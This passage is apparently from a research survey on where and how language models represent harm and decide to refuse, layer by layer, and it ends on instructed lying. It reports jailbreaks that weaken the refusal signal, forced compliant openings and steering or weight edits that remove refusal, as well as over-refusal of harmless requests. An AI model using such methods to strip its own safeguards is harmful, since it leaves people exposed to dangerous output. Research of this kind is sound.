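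This gives a harmfulness direction, which is the difference between harmful and harmless requests at the end of the instruction, and a refusal direction, which is the difference between refused and accepted requests at the last prompt token. In Llama-2, the cosine similarity between them is only about 0.1, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. But pushing a model along either direction makes it refuse harmless requests, so counting refusals cannot show that the directions do different things.

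Zhao and colleagues therefore designed a test in which recognising harm and refusing call for opposite answers. They put the request inside a question about whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. The results below are from their conference slides.

| Request inside the question | Answer without steering | After a push along the harmfulness direction | After a push towards refusal |
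|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless (making a cake) | No | Certainly (pushed towards "harmful") | No |
| Harmful | Certainly | No (pushed towards "harmless") | No |

The harmfulness direction changes the answer both ways, as it should if it affects how the model classifies the request. The evidence about the refusal direction comes mainly from the second row, because "No" in the first row could mean that the push did nothing. In the second row, the push turned "Certainly" into "No". If it had made the request look more harmful, the answer should have stayed "Certainly". The refusal direction seems to make words that express refusal more likely, even where "No" directly answers the question and the model isn't declining anything, which is a narrower effect than a decision to decline.

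A later replication by Reblitz-Richardson had mixed results. Pushing Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a 48-layer model, along a harmfulness direction flipped 33% of its answers about harm. In Llama-3.1-8B a first attempt flipped 23%, but a repeat that matched the size of the push and included random directions for comparison flipped none with the harmfulness direction. There is good evidence that the two directions are separate in the models' states. There is also good evidence that the harmfulness direction controls the model's judgement in some models, but little in Llama-3.1-8B.

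### Why a model can refuse a request it represents as harmless

Suppose a homeowner asks how burglars usually break in, in order to choose better locks. The model's state at the end of the question may resemble its states for harmless requests. But attention heads at the last prompt token can also draw directly on the words "break in". If safety training has linked such words to refusal, the model can refuse even though it represented the request as harmless a few tokens earlier. Zhao and colleagues observed this combination of a harmless state followed by a refusal state in wrongly refused requests. Individual words are a plausible cause, but their comparison of states does not test this.

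*Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) plotted a model's internal states for harmful requests and for harmless requests that it wrongly refused. The two groups were visibly separate at some middle layers and overlapped more in later ones. This is consistent with the middle layers still distinguishing the two kinds of request, and later layers increasingly representing that the model will refuse both.

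A model can also represent a request as harmful without refusing it, which helps attackers. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, some jailbreaks (prompts written to get past a model's safeguards) weakened the refusal signal while the harmfulness signal stayed strong. Retraining a model to accept harmful requests also left the harmfulness signal mostly intact, and they used that signal to build a detector called Latent Guard. *HARC* (2026) also finds separable directions for harmfulness and refusal but describes jailbreaks as suppressing both, so the harmfulness signal may not survive every attack. Its remedy is to fine-tune the model to couple the two directions. Harmfulness may not be a single direction, since the blog post *harmfulness directions in olmo* reports related but distinct directions for different kinds of harm in OLMo.

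The separation makes sense because models acquire the two abilities at different stages of training. Reblitz-Richardson traced both abilities through the versions of OLMo-3 that its developers published from many stages of training. The directions that represent moral content were almost in their final form by the end of pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. The refusal direction barely existed at that point. The cosine similarity between the later refusal direction and its nearest equivalent in the pretrained model was 0.155, about twice what a suitable random comparison gave. Safety training seems to have built refusal largely from scratch, on top of representations that already distinguished right from wrong.

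Zhao and colleagues' results are about positions in the text, so they do not show that a model recognises harm at an earlier layer than it decides to refuse. However, if the harm signal at the end of the instruction influences the last prompt token, it must do so at a later layer, because attention has to carry it there. In OLMo-3, Reblitz-Richardson looked for the attention heads that write the refusal signal at the template token just before the assistant's header. The ten strongest were all in layers 11 to 16 of 32, and nine of them attended mostly to the user's request. The strongest head accounted for 12% of the heads' total effect, the top ten for 45%, and the top 67 for 80%. MLP blocks supplied 38% of the signal. The analysis measured the signal at layer 16, so it could not have detected any heads that contribute later.

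### The layer at which Llama's refusal stops responding

Reblitz-Richardson also tested how long the refusal signal stays open to change. The experiments used pairs of similarly worded requests, such as one for help embezzling an employer's money and one for help managing it honestly. Copying internal states from the harmful request's run into the other run adds harm, and copying in the opposite direction removes it. For Llama-3.1-8B, the experiments used 36 pairs that differed only slightly in severity, all near the point where the model refuses about half the time. They measured how far the state just before the assistant's header moved along the refusal direction, not how often the model refused.

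| Model | Layers | Layer of the swap (relative depth) | Effect of removing harm | Clear effect? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 8 (25%) | −0.12 | Yes |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 12 (38%) | −0.11 | Yes |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 14 (44%) | −0.20 | Yes |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 16 (50%) | −0.014 | No |
| OLMo-3-7B | 32 | 16 (50%) | −0.62 | Yes |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 14 (50%) | −2.70 | Yes |

The scale differs between models, so only the presence of an effect can be compared. Reblitz-Richardson calls an effect coherent when its confidence interval excludes zero and most pairs move the same way. By that standard, removing harm moved Llama out of refusal at layers 8, 12 and 14 but not at layer 16, where the 95% interval ran from −0.084 to +0.052 and the signal fell in about half of the pairs, as it would by chance. OLMo-3 and Qwen2.5 still responded at their "read layers", the half-depth layers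 where Reblitz-Richardson took the main measurements.

Swaps that added harm at layer 16 still raised Llama's refusal signal, by 0.142 on average (interval 0.086 to 0.212), and moved it in the expected direction in 81% of pairs. Swaps that removed harm at this layer did not lower it. Because adding harm still worked, this failure cannot be explained entirely by the model no longer drawing information from the changed tokens. Llama's refusal of borderline requests therefore became fixed somewhere between layers 14 and 16, while requests it was not yet going to refuse could still end in refusal or compliance. In the 19-layer Sarvam-30B, steering towards refusal lost most of its effect a little later, at around 60% depth.

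Reblitz-Richardson summarises the imbalance in one score:

A = (a − b) / (a + b)

where a is the size of the effect of adding harm and b the size of the effect of removing it. The score is +1 if only adding has an effect, −1 if only removing does, and 0 if they are equally strong. For Llama at layer 16 it is (0.142 − 0.014) / (0.142 + 0.014), or +0.82. OLMo-3 scores about −0.21 at the same layer, so the two models look as if they refuse in fundamentally different ways.

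At layer 12, before Llama's decision is set, Llama scores −0.28 (interval −0.47 to +0.03) and OLMo-3 scores −0.54 (−0.81 to −0.32). Most of the apparent difference between the models came from measuring Llama after its decision had set. The two intervals overlap, so the models may not differ at all at layer 12. Llama's interval also includes zero, so the data do not show that removing harm has a larger effect than adding it in Llama at that layer. The evidence is stronger that Llama's score falls between layer 16, where it is +0.82 (0.19 to 0.98), and layer 12, because the layer 16 interval lies entirely above the layer 12 one.

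These experiments are small, with 36 pairs and four layers for Llama and 19 pairs for Qwen2.5. Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges that layer 12 was one of several reasonable choices for the Llama experiment. The size of the effect depends on the set-up. Removing harm at layer 12 gave an effect of −0.11 in the comparison across layers but −0.57 in a fuller test. OLMo-3 refused only about 17% of the most severe requests in a graded set, so the evidence about its commitment comes from the internal signal, and there are hardly any refusals to check that signal against.

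The models may also differ in what refusal depends on. Reblitz-Richardson swapped only the part of the state that represents moral content and measured how much of the full effect remained. In OLMo-3, across 42 pairs, this swap preserved 66% of the effect on the model's moral judgements but only 24% of the effect on refusal. Swapping a single harm direction preserved about as much of the effect on refusal (33%). In Llama at layer 12, swapping the moral part preserved 79% of the effect on judgements and 85% of the effect on refusal. Llama's refusals seem to depend on a broad moral assessment, and OLMo-3's on a narrower signal of harm. However, the interval for OLMo-3's gap between judgement and refusal includes zero, and Reblitz-Richardson estimates that it would take about 140 pairs to settle whether the gap is real.

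Removing refusal from Llama also damaged its moral judgement, as expected if the model uses its moral representations to refuse. Accuracy on 48 moral questions fell from 75% to 60% after the weight edit, while removing random directions of the same size left it at about 75%. OLMo-3's accuracy did not fall.

The fourth model, GPT-OSS-20B, has 24 layers and reasons in writing before it answers. Reblitz-Richardson inserted text at the start of this reasoning. When the text argued that a harmless request was dangerous, the model refused in 7 of 7 cases. When it argued that a harmful request was legitimate, the model complied in 6 of 10 cases, and in 5 of 10 when the test was repeated. The inserted text could therefore still overturn whatever the model had settled at the end of the prompt. No layer-by-layer test of commitment exists for this model.

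### Which weights carry refusal

The experiments described so far changed the model's states. Two studies from 2026 instead looked for the weights that produce refusal, and their results point to different layers.

Zong and colleagues transplanted weights from a safety-trained model into a matching model without that training. One pair had 28 layers (RealSafe-R1-7B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B) and the other had 32 (a safety-trained version of Llama-3.1-8B and its base model). They tested each hybrid on up to 30 harmful prompts per benchmark, all of which the safety-trained model refused and the other answered. In the 28-layer pair, transplanting all the MLP blocks produced 17 to 27 refusals out of 30, while transplanting all the attention blocks produced 2 to 10.

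They then transplanted the MLP blocks of four layers at a time. The table shows the number of refusals out of 30 for the 28-layer pair, with layers counted from 0.

| MLP layers transplanted | TwinPrompt | SGXSTest | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 4–7 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 8–11 | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| 12–15 | 6 | 0 | 7 |
| 16–19 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| 20–23 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 24–27 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

Zong and colleagues also ran a search that started with the most effective group of layers and kept adding the one that helped most. It selected layers 8 to 11 first in all six combinations of model pair and benchmark, but two of those selections depended on a tie-break. On SGXSTest, five groups tied in the 28-layer pair and no group produced any refusals in the Llama pair, so both ties were broken by a count of other safe answers. In the Llama pair, layers 8 to 11 produced at most 2 refusals out of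 30.

In a larger test on the 28-layer pair, with 100 harmful prompts, layers 8 to 11 again ranked first, with 13 refusals against 11 for layers 20 to 23. All the MLP blocks together produced 61. Transplanting the whole second half of the network, attention included, produced 44 refusals, and the first half only 24. In the Llama pair, however, the first half did better on two benchmarks and tied on the third. Layers 8 to 11 look like the best single place to start, but most of the refusals require combining weights from several depths. The combinations are also unpredictable, since adding another group sometimes reduced the number of refusals.

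Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *C-Δθ Circuit Restricted Weight Arithmetic for Selective Refusal*, used gradients to estimate how much a small change in each component of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct would change the output. They used this method to rank the output channels of every MLP block except the first. The top 20% were concentrated in layers 1 to 6 and in layer 31, the final layer, with few in between.

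Kasliwal and colleagues retrained only the selected channels to increase refusal, then did the same with an equal number from the bottom of the ranking. Across five categories of harm, refusal rates for harmful requests averaged 20 percentage points higher after retraining the top channels than after retraining the bottom ones. Retraining the bottom channels still raised refusals of crime-related requests from 42% to 65%. Training can therefore strengthen refusal through many channels, and the ranking identifies the more effective ones. The selections for any two categories shared 57% of the channels that appeared in either, whereas independent random selections would share about 11%.

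The two results are compatible because the methods measure different things. A transplant shows which weights have to change for refusal to appear in a model that lacks it. Early layers may be essential for understanding a request, but transplanting them will do little if safety training barely altered them. The final layer may turn a refusal signal into words, but it can't do so when the layers before it produce no such signal. Gradient attribution works on a model that already refuses, so it can identify both the early and final layers as important.

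The comparison that Kasliwal and colleagues used also favours the earliest and final layers. They ran the same harmful prompt twice, followed once by the opening of a refusal and once by the opening of a compliant answer. Because the request was the same in both runs, any computation that only recognises harm in it would largely cancel out. The runs differed only in the words after the request. Early layers are the first to process those words, and the final layer helps choose the next one. This comparison could easily miss a middle layer that decides whether to refuse. This explanation is an inference, and running both methods on the same pair of models with the same prompts would test it.

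### Prompt differences at layer 1, refusal at layer 31

*Question, Then Affirm* (Xu, Wang and Zhu, November 2026) reports an unusually wide gap between the depth at which a prompt's wording can be identified and the depth at which refusal can be predicted. The study tested the 64-layer Qwen3.5-VL-27B on 108 statements, each in three wordings. A simple classifier identified the wording of at least 323 of the 324 prompts at every layer, including layer 1. The AUC for predicting whether the model would refuse first passed 0.95 at layer 31 (48% depth) and reached 0.996 to 0.998 at layers 50 to 55 (78% to 86%).

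The three wordings had refusal rates ranging from 8% to 30%, so a classifier could partly predict refusals just by recognising the wording. A rough calculation from those rates gives such a classifier an AUC of about 0.65. The scores from layer 31 onward are far higher, so the states there contain something more closely related to refusal, though it could still include the topic of the statement.

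Xu and colleagues also took 13 cases where the model refused one wording of a prompt but not another, and copied the states of the last two prompt tokens from one wording to the other. They measured how much of the difference in first-word scores this transferred.

| Layer (relative depth) | Share of the difference transferred (median) |
|---|---|
| 1–24 (up to 38%) | 3% or less |
| 33 (52%) | 13% |
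| 37 (58%) | 40% |
| 48 (75%) | 60% |
| 51 (80%) | 87% |

In this model, a probe at layer 33 could already predict refusals with an AUC above 0.95, but swapping the states of the last two tokens at that layer had little effect on the first word of the response. Those tokens held most of the information that determines the first word only in later layers. At layer 33, that information was probably still at earlier positions. In a separate test on seven prompts at layer 52, copying the states of the last 22 tokens removed the refusal in all seven, while copying only the final token's state removed it in four.

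These depths are consistent with the earlier commitment in Llama-3.1-8B, because a patching curve shows the layer at which information reaches the end of the prompt. Qwen3.5-VL-27B may have settled the refusal at other tokens many layers before.

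## Refusal: producing the words in the late layers and over several tokens

Once a model settles on refusing, later layers still have to turn that result into words. Kompella and Mahajan's study of Sarvam-30B is the most detailed account of this step. They investigated why the model often complies with harmful requests in Hindi or Tamil that it refuses in English.

### Harm at layer 11 and refusal at layer 18 in Sarvam-30B

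Kompella and Mahajan used 100 harmful prompts, each paired with a harmless counterpart, in English and five Indian languages. They computed two directions at each of the model's 19 layers, numbered 0 to 18. For the harm direction, they compared harmful prompts with their harmless counterparts while the model read the prompt. For the refusal direction, they compared runs that ended in refusal with runs that ended in compliance, at the point where the model refuses or complies.

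The middle layers represent harm in nearly the same way whatever the language. At layer 11, the harm directions of any two Indian languages have a cosine similarity of about 0.95, and the similarity between English and an Indian language is about 0.90. A probe identifies the language of the text with 99.6% accuracy at layer 1, 40% at layer 11 and 96% at layer 18 (chance is 17%). The harm signal is stronger in English, with a length of 37.4 compared with 22 to 25 in the Indian languages, which may explain part of the gap in refusals.

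The change that accompanies refusal is almost perpendicular to the harm direction. Their cosine similarity does not exceed 0.10 at any layer when all languages are pooled. The change grows from layer to layer and is largest at layer 18, but some of that growth may be unrelated to refusal, because the states at that layer are unusually large in general.

The harm signal still affects refusal, but only up to the middle layers. In the steering sweep, a push towards "harmful" at layer 5 made the model refuse 87% of the harmful prompts it had complied with. The figure was 93% at layer 8 and 80% at layer 10, but only 47% at layer 12 and 29% at layer 14.

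Refusal can be settled near layer 12 but appear in words only at layer 18 if different layers do the two jobs. Suppose layers up to about 12 respond to the harm signal and store a refusal signal along another direction, which layers 14 to 18 use to raise the scores of refusing words. A push towards "harmful" at layer 14 then comes too late, because the layers that respond to harm have already run. It also adds almost nothing to the refusal signal, because the two directions are nearly perpendicular. If harm and refusal shared a direction, the same push would have raised the refusal signal.

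This explanation fits the data, but others might too. Some of the decline after layer 10 may have occurred only because a push of fixed size was too weak there. If later layers use the refusal direction, pushing along it should also produce refusals, but it produced at most one in five attempts. The direction may therefore record the refusal without helping to cause it, though five attempts are too few to rule out an effect.

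The percentages are also imprecise. For layer 10 at the same strength, the sweep gives 80%, but the paper's main test gives 65%, with a 95% interval of 50% to 78%. The drop between layers 8 and 14 is far too large to be noise of this size, but the difference between 87% and 93% could easily be.

### Why one push faded and repeated pushes worked

In the sweep, Kompella and Mahajan repeated each push at every token. They also tried a single push at layer 10 during one pass through the model, and used the logit lens to follow the probability of a refusing word. The push made that word about 5.5 times as likely at layer 10, about five times as likely at layer 12, and less than twice as likely at layer 14. At layer 18, the word was less likely than without the push. Pushing at several layers in the same pass extended the effect by only one or two layers.

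Sarvam-30B writes out its reasoning before it answers, which may explain the difference. Without any push, the refusing word had a probability of around 10⁻¹⁷ at layer 18, so no modest push could have made it the next word. But a push can make the reasoning a little more cautious. Once the model has written that a request looks harmful, every later token is conditioned on that sentence. Later tokens can also attend to the altered states at earlier positions. Repeated pushes could work through either mechanism, and the experiments do not distinguish between them.

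"Settled near layer 12" can therefore describe only a single pass. The harm signal loses most of its influence after about that layer, but every new token starts another pass in which layers 0 to 12 can respond to harm again. The refusal of a whole request builds up over many such passes.

### The blocks that write the refusal

Two attribution methods suggest that refusal words gain their scores in the last layers of Sarvam-30B. Direct logit attribution measures what each block adds to the final score of a refusal word. By this measure, the expert blocks add to refusal in layers 14 to 16, subtract 3.0 at layer 17 and add 2.5 at layer 18. The second method uses gradients to include effects that pass through later blocks. By that measure, the expert block at layer 18 contributes +9.5 and the attention block in the same layer contributes −8.9, while all other layers contribute close to zero.

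The attention block at layer 18 therefore makes refusal less likely. Halving its output made the model refuse about half of the harmful prompts it had complied with, with little loss of fluency. So the outcome could still change at the last layer, even though the harm signal had lost most of its influence by then.

Languages may also diverge in the late layers. Kompella and Mahajan listed the ten experts at each layer whose use correlated most strongly with harm. English shares five to seven of these with each Indian language at layer 11 but at most two at layer 18. After a shared judgement of harm, the model may therefore use different experts in different languages, and some of these experts may be worse at producing a refusal. No experiment has yet tested this by changing which experts the model uses.

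Qwen3-30B-A3B, a 48-layer mixture-of-experts model, has a similar arrangement. An expert block in the model's last layer, layer 47, contributes +10.2 to refusal, and an attention block at layer 40 contributes −10.2. The researchers ran this model without written reasoning, so these results do not test their claim that refusal builds up over many tokens.

Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, found a similar division of labour in ordinary models. They compared 18 pairs of Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Each pair consists of a base model and a version with further training as an assistant. Their measure applies the logit lens to the state h before and after each block:

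support for refusal(h) = log Σ exp(z_r) − log Σ exp(z_c)

The first sum covers the scores of refusing words, and the second covers the scores of complying words. A block's contribution is the change in this quantity, averaged over harmful prompts, minus the same average for harmless prompts.

Attention blocks, especially early ones, contributed most to distinguishing harmful from harmless prompts, while MLP blocks contributed most to making refusal words more likely. Assistant training increased this MLP contribution in all 18 pairs of base and trained models, but it did not systematically make harm easier to detect. Training also shifted the MLP contribution toward later layers. The last quarter of the layers supplied a median of 23% of the positive MLP contribution in base models and 64% in trained models.

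The logit lens is biased towards late layers, but Weng and colleagues also applied it to the base models, so this bias cannot easily explain the rise from 23% to 64%. The prompt format is a more serious confound, because only the assistant models were given prompts in a chat template. In six pairs of models given identical input, the MLP contribution still increased, but its distribution over the layers varied between models.

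### Late attention heads and the wording of a refusal

No single attention head seems to produce the final refusal in the 32-layer Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026) mostly studied harmless tasks that the model wrongly refuses, such as judging the sentiment of "How to kill a person?". They copied one head's output at the last token from a prompt the model answered into one it refused. Copying each of the three strongest heads, two in layer 29 and one in layer 30, reversed 3 of 49 wrongful refusals. Copying any of the 15 heads they report reversed none of 10 refusals of harmful requests.

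They conclude, cautiously, that many late heads contribute to the refusal. Another explanation is that the copies were made too late to change the result. Reblitz-Richardson found that in the same model, removing harm had stopped lowering the refusal signal by layer 16. If the result is already in the residual stream by then, replacing one head's output at layer 29 leaves nearly all of it in place. A third possibility is that MLP blocks write most of the refusal, as they do in the models Weng and colleagues studied. Changing the whole state had a much larger effect. Steering at layer 30 alone cut wrongful refusals from 55% to about 18%.

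Some late features affect how a refusal sounds. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* used a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits a state into thousands of features that each tend to respond to one kind of content. In the 42-layer Gemma-2-9B-IT, the layer-9 features that best distinguished harmful from neutral prompts concerned procedures, such as step-by-step guides and chemical reactions. Those at layer 31 concerned apologies, safety warnings and calls for help.

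Removing the 250 strongest of these features at layer 31 often changed "I cannot provide instructions" into "This is a dangerous request". The model formally refused all 20 harmful prompts before the removal, but afterwards it formally refused 75% of them, deflected 15% and did neither for 10%. So the features mostly affect wording, but removing them also weakened some refusals.

In the study, adding the direction for harmful content at layer 20 changed the wording of the model's refusals, but the model still refused. When asked about its hidden instructions, it normally declines by describing itself as a language model. With the direction added, it declined by saying that an answer could harm others. Words and phrases about danger and harm rose from 2.6 to 10.4 per 100 tokens, compared with at most 2.2 for random directions. Part of the increase comes from stock phrases such as "I cannot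 provide", which the study counted as content about harm. The study used only ten questions about hidden instructions and tested the removal of features at just three layers.

### Questions that the model refuses until it has to pick a letter

Whether a model refuses can depend on the format of the answer. Epifantsev and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B 3,668 questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity in two formats. When the models answered in their own words, Llama refused in about 10% of attempts and Qwen in about 1%. When they had to output only the letter of a multiple-choice option, they almost never refused. In this format, Llama almost never refused even the questions it had refused in at least six of ten open-ended attempts, and it chose the right letter about as often for these as for the others.

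The probability that Llama's first word is "I" is a good measure of refusal, because 99.5% of its open refusals began with "I" and only 1.7% of its other replies did.

| What the researchers measured | Llama-3.1-8B (32 layers) | Qwen3-8B (36 layers) |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct letter rises (multiple choice) | 15–18 (47–56%) | 22–25 (61–69%) |
| Probability of a refusing word rises (open question) | 11–25 (34–78%) | 16–35 (44–97%) |
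| Refusal direction is clearest | 11 (34%) | 16 (44%) |

In the open-ended form, the probability of the refusing word rises slowly, over 15 layers in Llama and 20 in Qwen. In the multiple-choice form, it stays near zero at every layer, while the probability of the answer letter rises within four layers. Epifantsev and colleagues infer that the model's quick commitment to a letter suppresses the slower build-up of refusal.

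The order of events in Llama suggests instead that the instruction to answer with a letter probably stopped refusal from forming. At layer 11, the states for questions that Llama usually refused had a cosine similarity of 0.11 to 0.12 with the refusal direction in the open form, but only about 0.035 in the multiple-choice form, close to the 0.03 or so for harmless prompts. The refusal signal was already missing four layers before the letter's probability began to rise.

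A test of the prompt's wording supports this. Telling Llama that it faced a multiple-choice question left the probability of a refusing word between 0.34 and 0.52. Adding an instruction to reply with only a letter cut the probability from about 0.5 to 0.05, whether the instruction appeared in the system prompt or the user's message, while the options alone did not have this effect.

The paper's main causal evidence that the letter and refusal compete comes from removing ten attention heads that support the letters, in roughly layers 24 to 31 of Llama. This lowered the correct letter's probability from 0.77 to about 0.65 and raised the refusing word's from under 0.01 to 0.05. Removing random heads from the same layers had almost no effect. But probabilities add up to 1, so weakening the letters also raises the probability of other words, and 0.05 is far below the refusing word's probability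 on open questions. In Qwen, removing the equivalent heads did not restore refusal.

The refusal curve may also be flat because of how the lens was trained. The researchers trained a separate tuned lens on multiple-choice prompts, which rarely produce refusals, so the lens may have learned to give refusing words a low probability at every layer. The comparison at layer 11 does not depend on the lens.

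### The first few tokens of the reply

When a model answers without written reasoning, whether it refuses depends heavily on how its reply starts. In 2024, Qi and colleagues traced this in Llama-2 and Gemma models to safety training that mostly affects the first few tokens of a reply, so forcing the model to begin by complying bypasses it. They argued that limiting changes to the probabilities of those tokens during later fine-tuning would make safety training harder to undo.

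Training can extend the effect further into the reply. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly training suppressed each token of 200 unsafe replies. Between positions 20 and 100, the average suppression across three models was 3.3 with a standard method and 9.0 with the paper's staged method. Models trained with the staged method also resisted forced openings better. The standard method still had some effect at those positions, so safety training is strongest over the first few tokens and continues more weakly after them.

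A model that has started to comply can still represent the harm after its tendency to refuse has faded. Zhang and colleagues inserted the tokens that normally open the assistant's turn into the middle of a reply. At these tokens, a probe could distinguish harmful replies from harmless ones, and this became easier as the reply got longer. The signal was much weaker at the ordinary words of the reply.

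*What the model knows but does not say* (2026) found a similar gap between noticing harm and refusing in a medical model, using a method that puts the model's internal states into words. Concern about safety appeared in these descriptions while the model was reading 11 of the 14 requests it went on to refuse, and none of 20 harmless ones. It also appeared for six harmful requests that the model complied with. Signs of an explicit refusal were mostly absent until the model began to answer. The paper suggests that the model commits to refusing only then, but the method may miss an earlier decision that it cannot put into words.

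### Refusal during written reasoning

Reasoning models seem to produce the refusing words only after their written reasoning ends. In six Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, Weng and colleagues could detect harm at every point they sampled. The MLP contribution to refusal, summed over all layers, stayed weak a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the reasoning. It jumped to a median of 16.8 just before the first word of the answer, compared with 13.9 at the same point with reasoning switched off.

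*Refusal Falls off a Cliff* reports that, in models that do badly on safety tests, its probe's refusal score drops sharply in the last few tokens of the reasoning. Qwen3's reasoning models show little or no drop, and in some well-trained models the score rises. The drop seems to contradict the other study's result, but the two studies measure different things. A probe can detect an inclination to refuse long before any block raises the score of a refusing word.

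These results show when the words appear, but the reasoning may have settled the outcome much earlier. To test this, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, sampled five chains of reasoning for each prompt and five answers for each chain from each model, then scored every answer from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance). All 25 scores should be about the same if the prompt alone settles the outcome, whereas they should differ between chains but agree within each one if the reasoning settles it.

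| Model | Spread of scores for the same prompt | Spread for the same prompt and reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.045 | 0.003 |

The spread is the average standard deviation. Fixing the reasoning roughly halved it in the two DeepSeek models and almost eliminated it in GPT-OSS-20B, where it was already small because the model refused most of the prompts every time.

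Yamaguchi and colleagues tested where in the reasoning the outcome becomes fixed, using 32 prompts per model for which some chains of thought led to refusal and others to compliance. They kept the first sentence of a chain and had the model write the rest ten times, then did the same with the first two sentences, and so on. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the first sentence often fixed the outcome. For a request about identity theft, the model refused in all 15 attempts when the opening described someone else asking the question. It complied almost every time when a similar opening treated the question as the model's own. In GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome became fixed gradually over the whole chain.

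The difference may come from training. The DeepSeek model was trained to imitate the written reasoning of a larger model, while GPT-OSS-20B was trained with reinforcement learning and taught to reason about safety rules. But the models also differ in size, which could also explain the difference. The researchers picked prompts on which the reasoning mattered, so the results don't show how either model handles a typical request.

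Yang and colleagues separated the effects of the written reasoning and the internal states in the same DeepSeek model, using 100 harmful requests that it normally refuses. When they steered the internal states away from refusal, the model complied with 39% of the requests if it had to keep its original reasoning, and with 94% if it wrote new reasoning while being steered. When they kept the new reasoning but stopped steering, the model still complied with 48%. The written reasoning therefore determines a good part of the decision by itself, and the original reasoning can partly counteract a change to the internal states.

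In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) used a probe on a model's state before the first reasoning token, and could sometimes predict whether the model would call an external tool. Steering along that signal changed the choice in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and the test, and the reasoning then often justified the new choice. A decision may still change after a probe can predict it, and tool use may not work like refusal.

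In GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome is often predictable from the prompt but still depends on the reasoning. The model usually reaches the same verdict each time it reasons about a request, but it can reach a different one when Reblitz-Richardson inserts an argument for the other side. The model's internal state also moved along the refusal direction as the inserted argument became stronger. However, it moved at least as far along about one in five random directions, so this does not confirm that the refusal direction carries the change.

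The only evidence about layers during reasoning is indirect. Yamaguchi and colleagues computed one refusal direction from the tokens at the end of the prompt and another from the reasoning tokens, and looked for the layer whose direction was most effective to remove.

| Model | Layers | Best layer, end of prompt | Best layer, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 32 | 15 (47%) | 23 (72%) |
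| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 28 | 17 (61%) | 21 (75%) |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 17 (47%) | 23 (64%) |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 24 | 15 (63%) | 19 (79%) |

In all four models, the best direction came from a later layer during reasoning than at the end of the prompt. Refusal may take more layers to form during reasoning, or the states there may just be closer to the words of a refusal that the model is already writing. The researchers removed each direction at every layer, so the experiment shows where the direction is clearest but not where the model uses it.

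## True and false answers

When a model does not refuse, its answer can be true or false. Most research on this uses short statements, such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan", which the model has to label "True" or "False". Some prompts tell the model to be honest and others tell it to lie. A layer may encode whether the statement is true, whether the model was told to lie, and which answer the model will give.

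| Statement | Instruction | Answer if the model obeys |
|---|---|---|
| True | Be honest | "True" |
| False | Be honest | "False" |
| True | Lie | "False" |
| False | Lie | "True" |

Any two of these columns determine the third, but no single column predicts another. For example, half of the true statements lead to the answer "True" and half to "False". Testing a probe on all four kinds of prompt can therefore show which property it detects. Among the lying prompts alone, the answer is always the opposite of the statement's truth value, so a probe that predicts one also predicts the other.

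A false answer may also be a mistake rather than a lie. To limit such mistakes, researchers mostly use easy questions or ones the model gets right when it isn't asked to lie.

### Wrong examples and instructed lies in 2023

Early evidence on depth came from models that gave false answers without being told to. Halawi and colleagues gave models up to 40 worked examples of a classification task, such as judging the sentiment of a sentence, with every label wrong. In the 28-layer GPT-J, average accuracy over 14 datasets was 65.5% after correct examples and 37.4% after wrong ones. When they read the answer after layer 16 (57% depth) instead of the last layer, accuracy after wrong examples rose to 47.7%, so the later layers had made these answers worse.

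Attention heads caused most of this late damage. Switching off only the heads after layer 16 gave 47.6%, compared with 38.0% for switching off only the MLP blocks. Some of these heads copy the labels of earlier examples.

The effect was much smaller in two other models. Removing the late layers raised accuracy from 42.0% to 44.6% in GPT-2 XL and from 45.2% to 46.1% in GPT-NeoX. Even in GPT-J, the gap between correct and wrong examples had already reached 16 of its final 28 percentage points at layer 16.

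Campbell, Ren and Guo (2023), in *Localizing Lying in Llama*, studied Llama-2-70B-chat, which has 80 layers, under explicit instructions to lie. They trained probes to recognise true statements under an honest prompt, then tested them under a lying prompt. Many probes remained about 90% accurate in the early and middle layers, but after about layer 23 (29% depth), many fell to as low as 10%.

They then copied the outputs of attention heads from honest runs into lying runs. Copying all the heads in layers 19 to 23, over the last 25 tokens, raised the share of correct answers from 2% to 63%. Copying just 46 of those heads raised it to 83% on the same set of science facts. Later layers still had access to the instruction to lie in the system prompt, so the copying would have had little effect if those layers reversed the answer.

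The result also depended on how many tokens the copy covered. With the 46 heads, copying at the last token alone gave only 9% correct answers, compared with 35% for the last five tokens and 70% for the last 15. Much of the computation that produced the lie therefore took place at tokens before the final one.

Campbell and colleagues also applied direct logit attribution to the gap between the model's scores for "True" and "False". Attention blocks before layer 40 contributed almost nothing to this gap, and those in layers 45 to 75 (56% to 94% of the model's depth) contributed most of it. In this model, the layers that process the instruction to lie come more than 20 layers before those that produce the answer.

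### The case for a late change of word

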